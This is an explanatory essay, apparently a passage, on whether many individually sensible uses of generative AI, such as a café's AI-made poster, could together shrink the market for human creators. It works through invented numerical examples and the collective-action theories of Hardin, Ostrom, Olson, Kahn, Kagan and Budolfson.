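# Can individually sensible uses of generative AI undermine the creative ecosystem they draw on?

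## What exactly is the claim?

Generative AI is software trained on large collections of existing works to produce text, images, music or video. A café owner who needs a poster for a jazz night can type a few lines into such a program and print the result the same afternoon. A few years ago she might have paid an illustrator. The AI poster saves her money and does no visible harm, so her choice seems sensible. Critics of generative AI argue that a great many choices like hers can together shrink or destroy the market that supports human creators, and that this will eventually hurt the people who saved money, including the café owner.

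That argument runs together several things that can be true or false separately. Spelled out, it needs four premises:

1. The AI version is the better deal for the individual buyer.
2. The choice has costs for other people that the buyer does not count.
3. Such choices are numerous enough to shrink human creative work substantially.
4. The shared loss exceeds the sum of the private savings.

If all four hold, the café owner faces a collective action problem, also called a social dilemma, in which each person does best by making one choice but all are worse off when everyone makes it.

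Premise 1 is the easiest to believe. OpenAI's September announcement of a new image model, *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026), describes a "Poster" template to which the user adds the wording and a style. The company opened the model to ChatGPT users on every pricing tier. Small businesses care about time as well as money. *Restaurants have been serving up fake food ads for decades* (Sataua, 2026) describes a San Francisco couple who used AI-generated pictures on a temporary menu while they opened their first restaurant and looked after three children under five.

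The café owner can be better off with a worse poster if it gives her more consumer surplus, the value a buyer gets from a purchase beyond the price she pays. Suppose, with invented figures, that a commissioned poster is worth $400 to her and costs $300, which leaves a surplus of $100. The AI poster is worth only $250 to her, because it looks like every other poster on the street, but it costs $10 in fees and time. Her surplus is then $240, which is $140 more than with the commissioned poster.

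Some of the drawbacks fall on the buyer. Reddit users compared the San Francisco restaurant's focaccia to a loofah. Washingtonian's *This bagel shop used ChatGPT for a Father's Day promotion* (2026) recounts how Buffalo & Bergen took down a ChatGPT image after online ridicule. In TechRadar's *Have you noticed AI slop everywhere lately?* (2026), Graham Barlow writes that AI-made event posters put him off the event. A customer who walks away costs the café itself money, which lowers the $250 and so counts against premise 1, but does not support premise 2. If AI posters drove away enough customers, the owner would go back to the illustrator and there would be no collective problem. Posts that spread because they are funny are a poor guide to whether customers in general react this way.

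Premise 2 concerns harmful externalities. Economists define an externality as an effect of a choice on other people that the chooser neither pays for nor is paid for. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025), a study of publicly reported incidents, gives a clear example from publishing. Several magazines received so many low-grade AI-generated submissions that their editors could not cope and closed their online portals. Each sender spent a few minutes, but the editors lost far more time, and uninvolved writers lost a place to send their work.

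An externality can also arise when no creator loses a fee. Stillman (2026), in *Just Because You Made the Poster With AI*, describes a flyer for a school bake sale that a parent had evidently made with AI. She doesn't begrudge the volunteer the time saved and would have done the same, but she found the flyer's blandness dispiriting. Presumably the parents' association would not have hired an illustrator anyway. If the flyer did any harm, it was to make the world slightly duller for everyone who had to look at it. That gives some support to premise 2 but none to premise 3.

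The same caution applies to large numbers. 404 Media's *We Are Living in a ‘ChatGPT Flyer Pandemic’* finds near-identical designs advertising surf lessons in Venice Beach, junk hauling in South Carolina and fundraisers in Texas, and OpenAI says its image models produce more than 3 billion pictures a week. Most of those pictures probably replaced nothing. Premise 3 depends on substitution, which means using AI output in place of work that someone would otherwise have paid a person to make. Only evidence on lost work can show how common that is.

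### Displacement and collective loss

Premises 1 and 3 on their own describe displacement, in which buyers find a cheaper supplier and the old suppliers lose work. Many public complaints about generative AI take this form. The Star's *Belfast artists ban 'cannibalising' AI art at festive market* (2025) reports that the Vault artists' collective in Belfast banned AI-generated work from its 2025 Christmas market, arguing that AI cannibalises the work of low-paid creatives. That may be a good complaint about who loses from a new technology, but it does not by itself imply that everyone ends up worse off.

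The café example shows the gap. Suppose the illustrator could earn $220 elsewhere in the time the poster would take. Losing the $300 commission then leaves her $80 worse off, while the café owner is $140 better off, so together they gain $60. If she has no other work, she can keep the job by cutting her price to $150, which leaves the owner slightly better off than the AI poster would. She then loses $150 and the owner gains $150.

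The café owner did not count the illustrator's loss, but it has a matching gain for the owner, so it does not belong under premise 2. Economists call it a pecuniary externality, an effect on others that works only through prices or lost sales. A thousand such losses can ruin a profession even while the total gain stays positive. For everyone to end up worse off, there must be a further loss that no one else's gain matches.

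Suppose 1,000 buyers are in the café owner's position, and each AI poster does a small harm to every one of them. Perhaps fewer illustrators remain for the jobs that need one, or the next poster has a blander stock of pictures to draw on. The table shows how a buyer fares when all 1,000 switch to AI, for three sizes of that harm.

| Cost of each AI poster to every buyer | Buyer's gain from her own switch | Buyer's loss from all 1,000 switches | Net result for each buyer |
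|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $140 | $0 | $140 better off |
| $0.05 | $140 | $50 | $90 better off |
| $0.20 | $140 | $200 | $60 worse off |

At a cost of 20 cents, every buyer would have been better off if they had all kept paying illustrators, yet no buyer has made a mistake. Each buyer's own poster costs her only 20 cents. The other $199.80 comes from other people's posters, and she can't recover it by giving up hers. At 5 cents, buyers have the same incentive to switch and still leave a real cost uncounted, but they come out ahead, so premise 2 is true and premise 4 is false. The illustrators' losses are additional in every row. At 5 cents, they are still too small to make the total negative, since each buyer gains $90 and each illustrator loses $80.

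Baumann, Akçay and Plotkin (2026), in *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse*, build the same comparison into a mathematical model. People work in pairs and share the benefit of what they produce. Each can do the work by hand at a cost *c*ₕ, hand it to AI at a lower cost *c*ₐ, or do nothing. The shared harm in this model is model collapse, the loss of variety and accuracy in AI models trained on the output of earlier models, and *m* stands for how much worse the AI's contribution becomes once everybody uses it. Take a task that people would have done by hand anyway. If there is no collapse, the switch to AI raises average welfare by *c*ₕ − *c*ₐ, which is simply the saving. If there is some collapse, but too little to stop everyone from switching, the change in welfare is

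*c*ₕ − *c*ₐ − *m*.

The sign depends on whether *m* is larger than the saving, which is premise 4 written as an inequality. The algebra doesn't determine the value of *m*. In the café's case, the shared harm might well come through the supply of illustrators rather than the quality of the software.

Buyers are all alike in both the table and the model, but real buyers differ. A chain that prints a poster every week saves far more than a publisher who needs one superb cover a year, and the publisher may suffer more if skilled illustrators become scarce. The total loss could therefore exceed the total saving while some buyers still gain. Premise 4 is only about the totals. The stronger claim that everyone loses also requires the harm to be spread fairly evenly.

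### What there is to lose in common

The creative ecosystem is what is at risk, meaning creators, their buyers and audiences, the stock of existing works, and the paid work through which newcomers learn. Some parts of it are private. An illustrator's working time, for example, belongs to her, and she sells it to one client at a time. A shared loss could arise in the parts that belong to nobody in particular.

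One such part is variety. *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026), a paper on how people adapt their thinking to AI tools, treats creative diversity across a population as a public good, meaning that one person can use it without leaving less for others and it is hard to exclude anyone from it. When an illustrator finds an unusual way to draw a trumpet, other illustrators can learn from it and passers-by can enjoy it without owing her anything. Because the café paid only for the poster, neither its owner nor the illustrator has much reason to think about this wider benefit when the commission disappears.

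A common-pool resource differs in that use depletes it. Many people can use it, as with the pasture in the tragedy of the commons, but what one takes the others cannot have. For example, some music streaming services set aside a share of their revenue for royalties and divide it according to how often listeners play each track. If that amount stays the same, plays of newly uploaded tracks reduce the payment to all the others. The paper on creative diversity also refers to a depleted "commons", which blurs the distinction a little, since borrowing a visual idea doesn't use it up, and the stock of ideas suffers instead when people stop adding to it.

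### How creators earn, and what copyright does

Creators earn in several ways, and many combine them. A commission is a fee for making a new work to order, such as the café's poster. Studios, newspapers, game companies and advertising agencies pay wages to their staff. A licence is permission to use an existing work for a fee, such as a photograph in a stock library. Royalties are payments that rise with sales or plays, and are usual for books and recorded music. With subscriptions, audiences pay a regular sum, either directly to a creator or to a platform that shares it among creators.

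Generative AI affects these incomes in different ways. A café owner who generates her poster directly replaces a commission or a stock licence. A novelist paid in royalties rather than by clients may have to compete with many more titles for the same readers. Staff on wages may notice no effect until an employer decides not to fill a vacancy.

Copyright exists because copying is cheap. A novel may take two years to write, but without legal protection a rival could copy it for almost nothing and sell it at a price that covers none of the cost of writing it. The law therefore gives the creator exclusive control over copying for a limited period, during which she can charge enough to recover her costs. This lets her exclude people from something that would otherwise be close to what economists call a public good.

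This protection matters most for licences and royalties, which depend on control over existing works. It does much less for the illustrator who never got the café's commission, because copyright covers particular works and not general styles or ideas. Unless the AI poster closely resembles a protected picture, using it in the café window will usually not infringe copyright. *Creative Ownership in the Age of AI* (2026), a theoretical paper about which AI outputs the law should permit, describes the difficulty of drawing the line elsewhere. Permitting nearly everything may give creators less reason to make new works, while forbidding a great deal preserves their income but denies the public some of what the technology could offer. Whether developers need permission to copy works for training is a separate dispute.

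### How researchers measure lost work

Most of the evidence on lost work rests on difference-in-differences, a method that compares the change in a group exposed to an event with the change in a similar group that was not exposed. *Difference-in-Differences Designs* (Baker, Callaway and colleagues, 2026) calls it arguably the most popular quasi-experimental design, meaning one used when researchers cannot assign exposure at random. On a hypothetical freelancing website, illustrators averaged ten jobs a month in the year before an image generator came out and seven in the year after. The generator may not account for the whole drop of three, since business may have been slow everywhere. Event photographers on the same site, whose work the generator cannot do, went from eight jobs to seven. If illustrators would also have lost one job without the generator, then the generator accounts for the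 other two: (7 − 10) − (7 − 8) = −2. David Card and Alan Krueger used the same reasoning to study minimum wages, comparing fast-food restaurants in New Jersey, which raised its minimum wage in 1992, with those in neighbouring eastern Pennsylvania, which did not (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, *Natural experiments help answer important questions*, 2021).

That calculation assumes that, without the event, both groups would on average have changed by the same amount, which Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues (2022) call the assumption of parallel trends. Nobody can observe illustrators in a world without the generator, so researchers usually check whether the two groups moved together in earlier years. *MSE-Optimal Difference-in-Differences Estimator* (2026) lists two further assumptions, that nobody changed course in anticipation of the event and that its effects did not spill over onto the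 comparison group. Spillover is a particular worry in creative work. If illustrators who lose jobs take up event photography, the photographers get fewer jobs each, and the estimate understates the damage. The subtraction would also cancel out any harm that reached both groups equally. Researchers can therefore use the method to test whether illustrators lost work relative to photographers, which bears on premise 3, but it is poorly suited to detecting the losses across the whole creative ecosystem that premises 2 and 4 are about.

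## Which kind of collective action problem would it be?

The café owner's choice could belong to several kinds of collective action problem, each with its own remedy. The best known, the tragedy of the commons, fits creative work rather poorly.

### An overgrazed pasture

Hardin (1968), in *The Tragedy of the Commons*, imagined a pasture open to all. A herdsman who adds an animal keeps all the proceeds when he sells it, but bears only a fraction of the damage from the extra grazing, which all the herdsmen share. He therefore keeps adding animals. The other herdsmen reason the same way, and together they ruin the pasture. Hardin was writing about population growth, and he concluded that people should give up the freedom to have as many children as they like.

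The café owner's incentives are like the herdsmen's. If her choice does 20 cents of harm to each of 1,000 buyers, herself included, she keeps the whole $140 saving and bears a thousandth of the harm. But imitating a style doesn't use it up the way grazing uses up a pasture. If illustration declines, it will be because people have stopped paying for new pictures, which is a problem of contributing too little rather than the herdsmen's problem of taking too much.

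Hardin also described a reverse case, pollution, in which people damage a commons by adding something to it. His examples range from sewage to unpleasant advertising signs, and he complained about the mindless music that shoppers have to hear. The bland bake-sale flyer and the AI-generated submissions that overwhelmed magazine editors fit this case. Hardin also thought that whether an act is wrong depends on the state of the system. A plainsman who killed a bison for its tongue when the herds were vast wasted nothing that mattered, but doing so with a few thousand bison left would be appalling. By that reasoning, the first AI poster on a street of hand-drawn ones may do no harm and the fortieth may do a good deal, so assuming that each poster does the same harm is a simplification.

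Hardin argued that private property can protect a pasture, but that pollution calls for laws or taxes because nobody can fence the air. Copyright protects a finished picture somewhat as a fence protects a pasture, but it doesn't protect the look of a whole street.

### When users manage a resource themselves

Hardin's general remedy was "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon", such as taxes and parking fines. Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who received the Nobel memorial prize in economics in 2009, replied that the users of a shared resource often govern it successfully by themselves. She and her colleagues screened more than 500 case studies and compared those with enough detail, mostly about fishing grounds and irrigation. Eighteen of 25 irrigation systems run by farmers performed well, and 33 of 44 groups of inshore fishers had informal rules about who could fish and how. These figures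 refute the idea that users can't succeed, but they don't show how often users succeed in general, because scholars may prefer to write about places where something interesting has happened.

Ostrom had hoped to find particular rules that went with success. Her team recorded 27 kinds of rule about who could use a resource and 112 about what users could take, when and where, and no single rule turned out to be the key. She settled on broader conditions:

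- Everyone knows who may use the resource and where it ends.
- The rules suit local circumstances, and those who benefit more bear more of the cost.
- Most users have a say in changing the rules.
- People who answer to the users, or are users themselves, watch both the resource and one another.
- Penalties start small and grow with repeated offences.
- Users can settle disputes quickly and cheaply.
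- The government recognises their right to make rules.
- If the resource is part of a larger system, local arrangements fit inside larger ones.

Two-thirds of the more than 100 studies that later tested these conditions supported them.

Her laboratory experiments help explain why. Eight people each divided a stock of tokens between a safe investment and a shared resource that paid less per token as the group used it more. The group would have earned most by putting 36 tokens into the shared resource. Standard theory predicted that self-interested players would put in 64, and players who couldn't talk to one another put in even more. Once they could talk face to face, earnings rose substantially, although nobody could enforce a promise. Groups that chose to set up their own fines reached 90 percent of the best possible result.

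Hardin later narrowed his claim. In Econlib's *The Tragedy of the Commons*, he wrote that an "unmanaged commons" ends in ruin, which implies that a managed one might not.

The Belfast artists who banned AI work from their Christmas market met several of Ostrom's conditions. They knew who belonged to the collective, made the rule themselves and could presumably see one another's stalls. Café owners in need of posters are more like the players who couldn't talk, because they mostly don't know each other and no boundary separates those who rely on illustrators from those who don't.

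### Why large groups fail to act

The economist Mancur Olson is a better guide if the danger to creative work is that people contribute too little to something they all use. In *The Logic of Collective Action*, Olson (1965) argued that rational, self-interested members of a large group won't contribute to a shared goal unless someone compels them or offers a separate reward, even if they all agree about the goal. This contradicted the common assumption that people with a shared interest will act on it. As evidence, he pointed to states' need for taxes, since even with the force of patriotism, no major state in modern history has managed to live on voluntary contributions.

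A café owner who commissions a poster gives up $140 to spare the 1,000 buyers a total of $200 of harm. This would be in her own interest only if she received more than 70 percent of the benefit, and she receives almost none of it. Olson treated small groups separately because one member's share of the benefit can be large enough to justify acting alone. A studio that hires most of the junior artists in its region might gain enough from their training to pay for all of it, but a café won't. Olson would not have expected poster buyers to organise either, because he counted consumers among the large groups that have a common interest and no organisation to defend it.

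Olson's reasoning applies to creators as well. In a competitive industry, each firm produces more as long as the price exceeds the cost of the next unit. The extra output lowers the price, and if demand doesn't grow enough in response, all the firms earn less. A firm that limited its output alone would earn even less, because it would get the same low price on fewer sales. Illustrators who use AI to produce twice as many pictures could lower one another's earnings in the same way.

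Illustrators would find it hard to agree to keep prices up, because almost all of them would have to join the pact. A few who stayed outside could take the customers. Lobbying for a new law is easier in one respect, because an illustrator who doesn't help takes nothing away from those who do. But what benefits a whole group may harm outsiders. Olson noted that tariffs, for example, help an industry at its customers' expense. Similarly, a pact that kept posters at $300 would help illustrators and cost the café owner money. Illustrators can therefore have a collective action problem even when society as a whole does not.

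### The railway at Ithaca

Alfred Kahn, an economist at Cornell University, described a different way that sensible choices can go wrong. As Futility Closet's *A Closed Road* (2016) recounts, a passenger train was once the only way to reach Ithaca, New York, in all weathers, but it was slow and uncomfortable, so people went by car, bus or plane when they could. The railway closed the line in May 1959 because it couldn't earn enough to keep running it, and the travellers who had been avoiding the train were dismayed to lose it.

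Kahn called this the "tyranny of small decisions" in a 1966 essay of that name. Each traveller had decided only how to make a particular trip, assuming the train would still be there next time. The railway based its one large decision, whether to run the line at all, on the sum of these small ones, without anyone asking the travellers whether the line should exist.

Kahn's test was for each person to consider how much she would pledge every year, in prepaid tickets, to keep the service available. To the extent that this exceeds what she actually spends on tickets, the closure is a market failure. Suppose, using invented figures, that the line costs $35,000 a year to run, and that 1,000 people would each pledge $50 but buy only $20 worth of tickets. Revenue is $20,000, so the line closes, although people value it at $50,000. If they would pledge only $30 each, or $30,000 in total, closing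 it is the right decision, even if they are sorry to lose it. Kahn's evidence that people would have pledged enough was mainly his own introspection.

Asking for real pledges might not have saved the train service. Olson considered a similar proposal and thought it would fail. If the service can survive without my pledge, I'm better off letting others pay. If it needs everyone's pledge, each person can hold out for a bribe.

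The café owner's situation is closer to Kahn's story than to the pasture. She uses AI for the jazz night and the weekly menu, and assumes that an illustrator will be available when she wants a mural for the café's tenth anniversary. But the illustrator may have relied on those smaller jobs for her income, just as the railway depended on fair-weather passengers, whom it lost to the bus and the airline. If the illustrator gives up, the café owner loses an option she valued but never paid for.

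The comparison has limits, because the railway was a single service that either ran or didn't, while illustration is done by many people, some of whom can work part-time or come back after a few years away. A café in Ithaca can also commission an illustrator in Lisbon. The option to commission would probably decline gradually, starting with the specialities that take longest to learn.

### The objection from ordinary competition

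An economist could accept all three models and still deny that the lost poster commission fits any of them, because it is a pecuniary externality, which competition causes all the time. *A Tale of Two Externalities* gives the example of a Burger King that opens in a town and takes profits from McDonald's. McDonald's can make as many burgers as before, but it sells fewer. Pollution that falls on a vineyard, by contrast, is a technical externality, because the winemaker gets less wine from the same land and labour.

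The illustrator can draw as well as ever but loses sales, as McDonald's does when a new restaurant takes some of its customers. If lost sales of this kind counted as damage to society, every new restaurant would be damaging, and so would self-checkout machines, because they reduce the demand for cashiers.

In a related argument about copyright, the US Copyright Office suggested that training AI on protected works may harm their market through dilution. Dilution occurs when the number of works grows faster than demand, so each work receives less income or attention. The R Street Institute, a free-market American think tank, calls this argument economically flawed and argues that the law should focus on whether training is a direct substitute for the original works.

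The objection holds against any argument that only adds up lost fees, though economic theory has exceptions, such as when people can't insure against losing their trade. It would not apply to at least four possible harms, because they don't work only through prices.

Losing the option to commission an illustrator is one such loss, although part of it works through prices. If fewer illustrators remain and they charge a publisher more, they gain what the publisher loses. No one gains when the publisher would pay enough to cover an illustrator's costs but nobody with the skill is left. An illustrator who expected high fees in five years might stay in the profession until then, which could prevent this loss, but she can't easily borrow against commissions that no one has promised her.

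Lost variety is a clearer case. If a commission disappears along with an idea that other illustrators could have borrowed, they will produce a staler poster from the same hours of work, much as the winemaker gets less wine from the same land.

Small commissions also train newcomers, and it is easy to overstate the harm from losing that training. A beginner who expects practice to raise her later earnings has a reason to accept low pay now, so she already takes that part of the benefit into account. The externality is only the benefit to other people, such as later clients and colleagues who learn from her.

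The fourth route is through the AI software. The European Parliament's *The economics of copyright and AI* (2025) concludes that copyright policy should concentrate on sustaining the flow of new, high-quality data. If human creators produce less, future models may have poorer material to learn from, which would harm everyone who uses them, including the café owner. AI companies can pay for the material they need, which would turn some of this harm back into an ordinary cost. But they will pay too little if rivals can train on the same works for free.

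### Prisoner's dilemma or tipping point

Even if these harms are large, the right response depends on how other buyers' choices affect one buyer's best choice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem*, Olson's logic has the structure of a prisoner's dilemma with many players. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by choosing selfishly, whatever the others do. At 20 cents of harm per poster, the café owner gains $139.80 by switching to AI, whether all the other buyers commission illustrators or none do.

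In a game with a tipping point, the best choice depends on how many others make it. Suppose an AI book cover always gives a publisher a surplus of $600, while a commissioned cover gives her $10 for every percentage point of publishers who still commission, because a busier trade has more and better illustrators. The tipping point is 60 percent, where the two options give the same surplus. If all publishers commission, each gets $1,000 and none wants to change. If only half do, a commission is worth $500, so more publishers switch to AI, which lowers the value of a commission further, until none commission and each gets $600.

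These publishers mainly need confidence in one another, because each wants to keep commissioning if she believes the others will. A temporary subsidy can therefore restore the better outcome, and it is much cheaper to start it early. When 55 percent still commission, slightly more than $50 a cover is enough to start a recovery, and the subsidy can end once the share has passed 60 percent. When nobody commissions, the subsidy has to start at more than $600 a cover.

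Even if the café owner were certain that the other 999 buyers would keep hiring illustrators, she would still save money by switching to AI. Only a lasting change in what she pays, or a binding rule, would change her choice, and she would return to AI as soon as either ended. Hardin distrusted appeals to conscience in such cases. He thought that people who heed them stand aside while everyone else exploits the commons, and that the others secretly consider them simpletons.

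A market can collapse suddenly without being a tipping game. The Ithaca railway closed when its revenue fell below a certain level, but a full train gave nobody a reason to prefer it to the bus on a fine day. The travellers had the incentives of a prisoner's dilemma, so a subsidy would have had to continue for as long as the line did. The market for cheap posters is probably similar, while specialised work that depends on a large pool of talent may have a true tipping point. How fast either market would shrink depends on what it costs illustrators to stay in business, and estimating that speed takes a fuller numerical model.

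### Who is playing

A platform that sells pictures or streams music is like a pasture with an owner, because it can limit what people upload and loses revenue if too many AI works drive audiences away. That gives it a reason to act that no single uploader has. The reason is weaker when the harm falls on creators who have nowhere else to sell.

The leading AI companies are few enough to form what Olson called a small group. Each might benefit enough from new human work to pay for some of it. But Olson expected small groups to provide too little of a shared good and their largest member to bear a disproportionate share of the cost. Creators who license work to these companies may also undercut one another, since one illustrator's pictures can make similar pictures less valuable for training.

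| Player | Tempting choice | What the player gains | Who bears the cost | Kind of problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers | Generate a picture instead of commissioning one | Money and time | Illustrators, whose lost fees have a matching gain; later buyers who need rare skills or fresh styles | Prisoner's dilemma for cheap jobs, perhaps a tipping point for specialised ones |
| Creators | Use AI to turn out more work | More sales for the same hours | Other creators, through lower prices or a smaller share of royalties | Competition among many sellers, mostly a pecuniary externality |
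| Platforms | Accept AI works without limit | More works to offer and more fees | Creators who become harder to find; audiences who search for longer | A commons whose owner bears part of the damage |
| AI companies | Train on existing works without paying for new ones | Cheaper training data | Creators; later, rival companies and all users of AI, if new human work dwindles | A shared good that a small group may partly fund |

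## How could many small savings shrink a whole market?

A lost commission doesn't by itself hurt other buyers, so a figure such as 20 cents of harm per poster needs an explanation. One possibility is that illustrators need a minimum amount of work to stay in business, and buyers value having them available. An invented example shows how the losses then add up.

### Ten illustrators and a thousand buyers

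In this invented market, 1,000 businesses each need one picture a year, and 10 illustrators each need 100 commissions a year to stay in business. As with the café owner's poster, a commission leaves the buyer $100 better off and an AI picture leaves the buyer $240 better off, so switching gains each buyer $140 a year. Each illustrator's presence is also worth $20 a year to every buyer, including those who don't hire that illustrator, because a buyer like the café owner may want a mural from them one day and because other illustrators pick up ideas from their work.

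When there is too little work for all the illustrators, one leaves and the others take over her clients, so the market loses one illustrator for every 100 lost commissions. The table compares the buyers' position at several stages with their position at the start, when they all commissioned illustrations.

| Buyers who have switched | Illustrators left | Each buyer who has switched | Each buyer who still commissions | All buyers together |
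|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9 | $120 better off | $20 worse off | $6,000 worse off |
| 500 | 5 | $40 better off | $100 worse off | $30,000 worse off |
| 700 | 3 | No change | $140 worse off | $42,000 worse off |
| 1,000 | 0 | $60 worse off | None left | $60,000 worse off |

Once all 1,000 buyers have switched, each has saved $140 but lost $200, so each is $60 worse off. The buyers as a group lose money from the start, because every 100 switches save $14,000 but cost them $20,000. But early switchers don't notice. At the halfway point, the half who have switched are $40 ahead and could truthfully say that AI has been good for them. The other half are $100 behind, and each can gain $140 by switching too.

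Now suppose that an illustrator's presence is worth $10 to each buyer instead of $20. Every 100 switches still save buyers $14,000, but now cost them only $10,000. When everyone has switched, the ten illustrators are gone, as before, but each buyer has gained $140 and lost $100, and so is $40 better off.

The same buyers switch and the same illustrators leave in both cases, so we can't tell which case we are in by counting lost commissions or closed studios. The answer depends on whether an illustrator's presence is worth more or less than $14 a year to each buyer, and that value has no market price because nobody charges for it.

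The example assumes that illustrators earn as much elsewhere, so they lose nothing by leaving the trade and have no reason to cut their prices to stay in it. If each lost commission instead cost an illustrator $80, as in the café example, illustrators would lose $80,000 in total. With a presence worth $10, the buyers' combined gain is $40,000, so buyers and illustrators together would be $40,000 worse off even though every buyer came out ahead. The dividing line would fall from $14 to $6.

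The example also treats every departure as equally harmful, though later ones would probably do more harm. Losing one of ten illustrators leaves a town with nearly as much choice as before, but losing the last leaves it with none. Suppose the first departure costs each buyer $4, the second $8, and so on up to $40 for the tenth. The first three departures would then each cost buyers less in total than they save from the switches that cause it, and each later departure would cost them more. Buyers as a group would do best if only 300 switched. But the 301st buyer has the same reason to switch as the first, and if all of them switch, each ends up $80 worse off.

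Zhang (2026), in *Generative AI as a Non-Convex Supply Shock*, finds a similar pattern in a general equilibrium model, in which the different parts of a market adjust to one another. The harm there is congestion, as cheap content pollutes the supply of information, whereas in the model of Baumann and colleagues the AI itself gets worse. If congestion is low, welfare rises steadily as AI spreads. If it is high, welfare rises at first and then falls. Zhang's simulated economy also temporarily collapses, partly because people are slow to learn new skills, and then part of it recovers. In the example of the ten illustrators, the market doesn't recover because nobody new can enter the trade.

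### What one buyer changes

A single buyer will usually make no difference to how many illustrators there are. If 767 businesses are commissioning pictures, there is enough work for seven illustrators, and there would still be enough with 766. If exactly 700 are commissioning, one switch leaves the seventh illustrator short. A buyer who has no idea how many others will commission this year has a 1 in 100 chance of being in that position. With a presence worth $20, the expected loss from her switch is

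1/100 × $20 × 1,000 buyers = $200.

Switching saves her $140, and she bears only a thousandth of the $200 in expected harm, or 20 cents. She will switch if she considers only her own interests, but the savings don't justify the harm if she gives everyone's interests equal weight.

In *Do I Make a Difference?*, Kagan (2011) uses this reasoning to defend consequentialism, the view that we should judge acts by their results. Consequentialists seem to have trouble with collective harms, because they have no grounds for objecting to a single act that changes nothing, however bad the combined result of many such acts.

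Kagan's main example is buying a factory-farmed chicken. A butcher may order a new crate of 25 chickens each time he has sold 25. A customer who doesn't know the count has a 1 in 25 chance of triggering an order for 25 more, so the expected effect of her purchase is one more chicken ordered. The size of the crate doesn't matter, because a larger crate makes an order less likely but proportionally bigger. Kagan assumes that the chicken suffers more than the customer enjoys her dinner, and concludes that she shouldn't buy the chicken.

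The person who makes the 25th purchase is no more to blame than the other buyers, because what matters is the total. Kagan points out that if the butcher sells exactly 25 chickens in a day, any one of the 25 customers could have prevented the order by staying away. If he sells 67, no single customer could have prevented an order, not even the one who bought the 50th chicken. Likewise, at exactly 700 commissions, each of the 700 buyers is keeping the seventh illustrator in business.

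A quicker way to reach $200 is to divide the total loss of $200,000 equally among the 1,000 buyers. Kagan rejects this method because a person's share of what a group does may have nothing to do with the difference she makes. If five people save 25 lives when four of them would have been enough, equal division credits each with five lives, although any one of them could have stayed home without anyone dying. His case against the purchase therefore depends on the probability. He accepts that if reliable figures showed that today's total would be 67, buying the chicken would do no harm and he would have no objection on these grounds.

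The dullness of a street full of AI posters doesn't seem to have a threshold of this kind, since one more bland poster may make no noticeable difference. Kagan argues that there couldn't be a torture machine with 1,000 switches that together cause pain but each raise the current too little for the victim to feel. If we ask the victim after each switch whether he is in pain, he says no at the beginning and yes at the end, so at least one switch must change his answer. By the same argument, a passer-by who finds the street lively with no AI posters and dreary with forty must change her mind at some poster. That seems right, but it supports only a small chance that a given poster does some harm, and it doesn't establish how much worse off she is when she changes her mind.

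### How slack protects a market

Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, replies that we usually know more than Kagan allows, and that this knowledge makes the chance of one purchase crossing a threshold much smaller. Suppose Richard prints 20,000 paper T-shirts at the start of every month. For years he has sold between 14,000 and 16,000 of them, and a neighbour buys the rest as fuel for his stove. If Richard sold more than 18,000 this month, he would print 25,000 next month, so one more sale could lead to 5,000 more shirts. But the chance that sales will land exactly at that threshold is far below 1 in 5,000, so buying a shirt has almost no expected effect on how many Richard prints.

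Budolfson thinks real supply chains are similar. Shops and wholesalers always have some meat that goes out of date and ends up in pet food, and this slack absorbs small changes in demand. The slack need not be large, as long as it is reliable. He compares it to voting, where the chance of casting the deciding vote becomes tiny once we know one candidate has a solid lead. He also says producers may barely respond even when a change in demand does reach them. Cattle ranchers, for instance, tend to raise as many animals as their land and budget allow, so a one-cent change in price would hardly affect the size of their herds.

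Illustrators also have slack, and it doesn't take much to reverse Kagan's verdict. An illustrator who needs 100 commissions may usually get 130, and in a bad year she may live on savings or teach an evening class. In the invented market, a switch does more harm than good only if the chance of driving someone out is above 0.7 percent ($140 divided by $20,000), or about 1 in 143. A buyer who cares about everyone equally should therefore refrain if the chance is 1 in 100, but switch if it is 1 in 10,000, because the expected harm is then only $2.

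But if all 1,000 buyers reason this way, the illustrators still lose every commission, and the buyers still end up $60 worse off. Budolfson would agree, since he accepts that what people do together can matter greatly. He argues that the expected effect of one person's act can't explain why that person ought to hold back.

Budolfson's argument is strongest where demand is stable, as it is for Richard's T-shirts. Suppose instead that commissions are falling by 100 a year, so that one illustrator leaves every year. A buyer who switches for good brings each departure forward by a hundredth of a year, or between three and four days. Each departure then costs the 1,000 buyers an extra $200 between them (a hundredth of $20,000). With one departure a year, that comes to $200 a year, which is Kagan's figure again. Slack does not change this. If every illustrator can survive on 70 commissions instead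 of 100, they all leave later, but one buyer's switch still brings each departure forward by the same few days. So Budolfson is probably right about a single purchase in a steady market, and Kagan is closer to the truth about a lasting change of habit in a shrinking one.

### When firms lose one another's customers

Buyers could also harm one another through lost sales. People who lose their jobs to AI have less to spend, and some of that spending would have gone to the firms that replaced them. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) models this effect. Tsoukalas, quoted in HCAMag's *How does the 'AI layoff trap' hurt your business?*, explains that a firm keeps the savings from a layoff, while the lost demand "gets spread thin across the entire economy".

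The model has *N* identical firms, and each has *L* tasks to do. A worker costs a wage *w* per task and AI costs a smaller amount *c*, so automating a task saves

*s* = *w* − *c*.

A displaced worker recovers a fraction *η* of the lost wage, from a new job or from benefits. Workers spend a fraction *λ* of their income on what these firms sell. Each automated task therefore removes from the whole sector spending of

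*ℓ* = *λ*(1 − *η*)*w*.

The firms share customers equally, so the firm that automates the task loses only *ℓ*/*N* of this, and its rivals lose the rest.

Firms automate the easy tasks first, and each further task is harder to hand over to AI. If a firm has already automated a share *α* of its tasks, fitting AI to the next one costs *kα*, where *k* measures how quickly the difficulty rises. The firm goes on automating until the saving from one more task equals its own costs, *s* = *ℓ*/*N* + *kα*. Solving for *α* gives the share that each firm chooses when it acts alone:

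*α* = (*s* − *ℓ*/*N*)/*k*.

If the firms could decide together, they would count the whole of the lost spending and not just an *N*th of it. Replacing *ℓ*/*N* with *ℓ* gives the share that maximises their combined profit:

*α* = (*s* − *ℓ*)/*k*.

Subtracting the second share from the first gives the excess automation:

*ℓ*(1 − 1/*N*)/*k*.

These formulas apply as long as both shares lie between 0 and 1. The excess is zero for a monopolist, because it bears the loss of every customer it impoverishes, and the excess grows with the number of competitors. In this model, more competition therefore leads to a less efficient result, contrary to the usual expectation.

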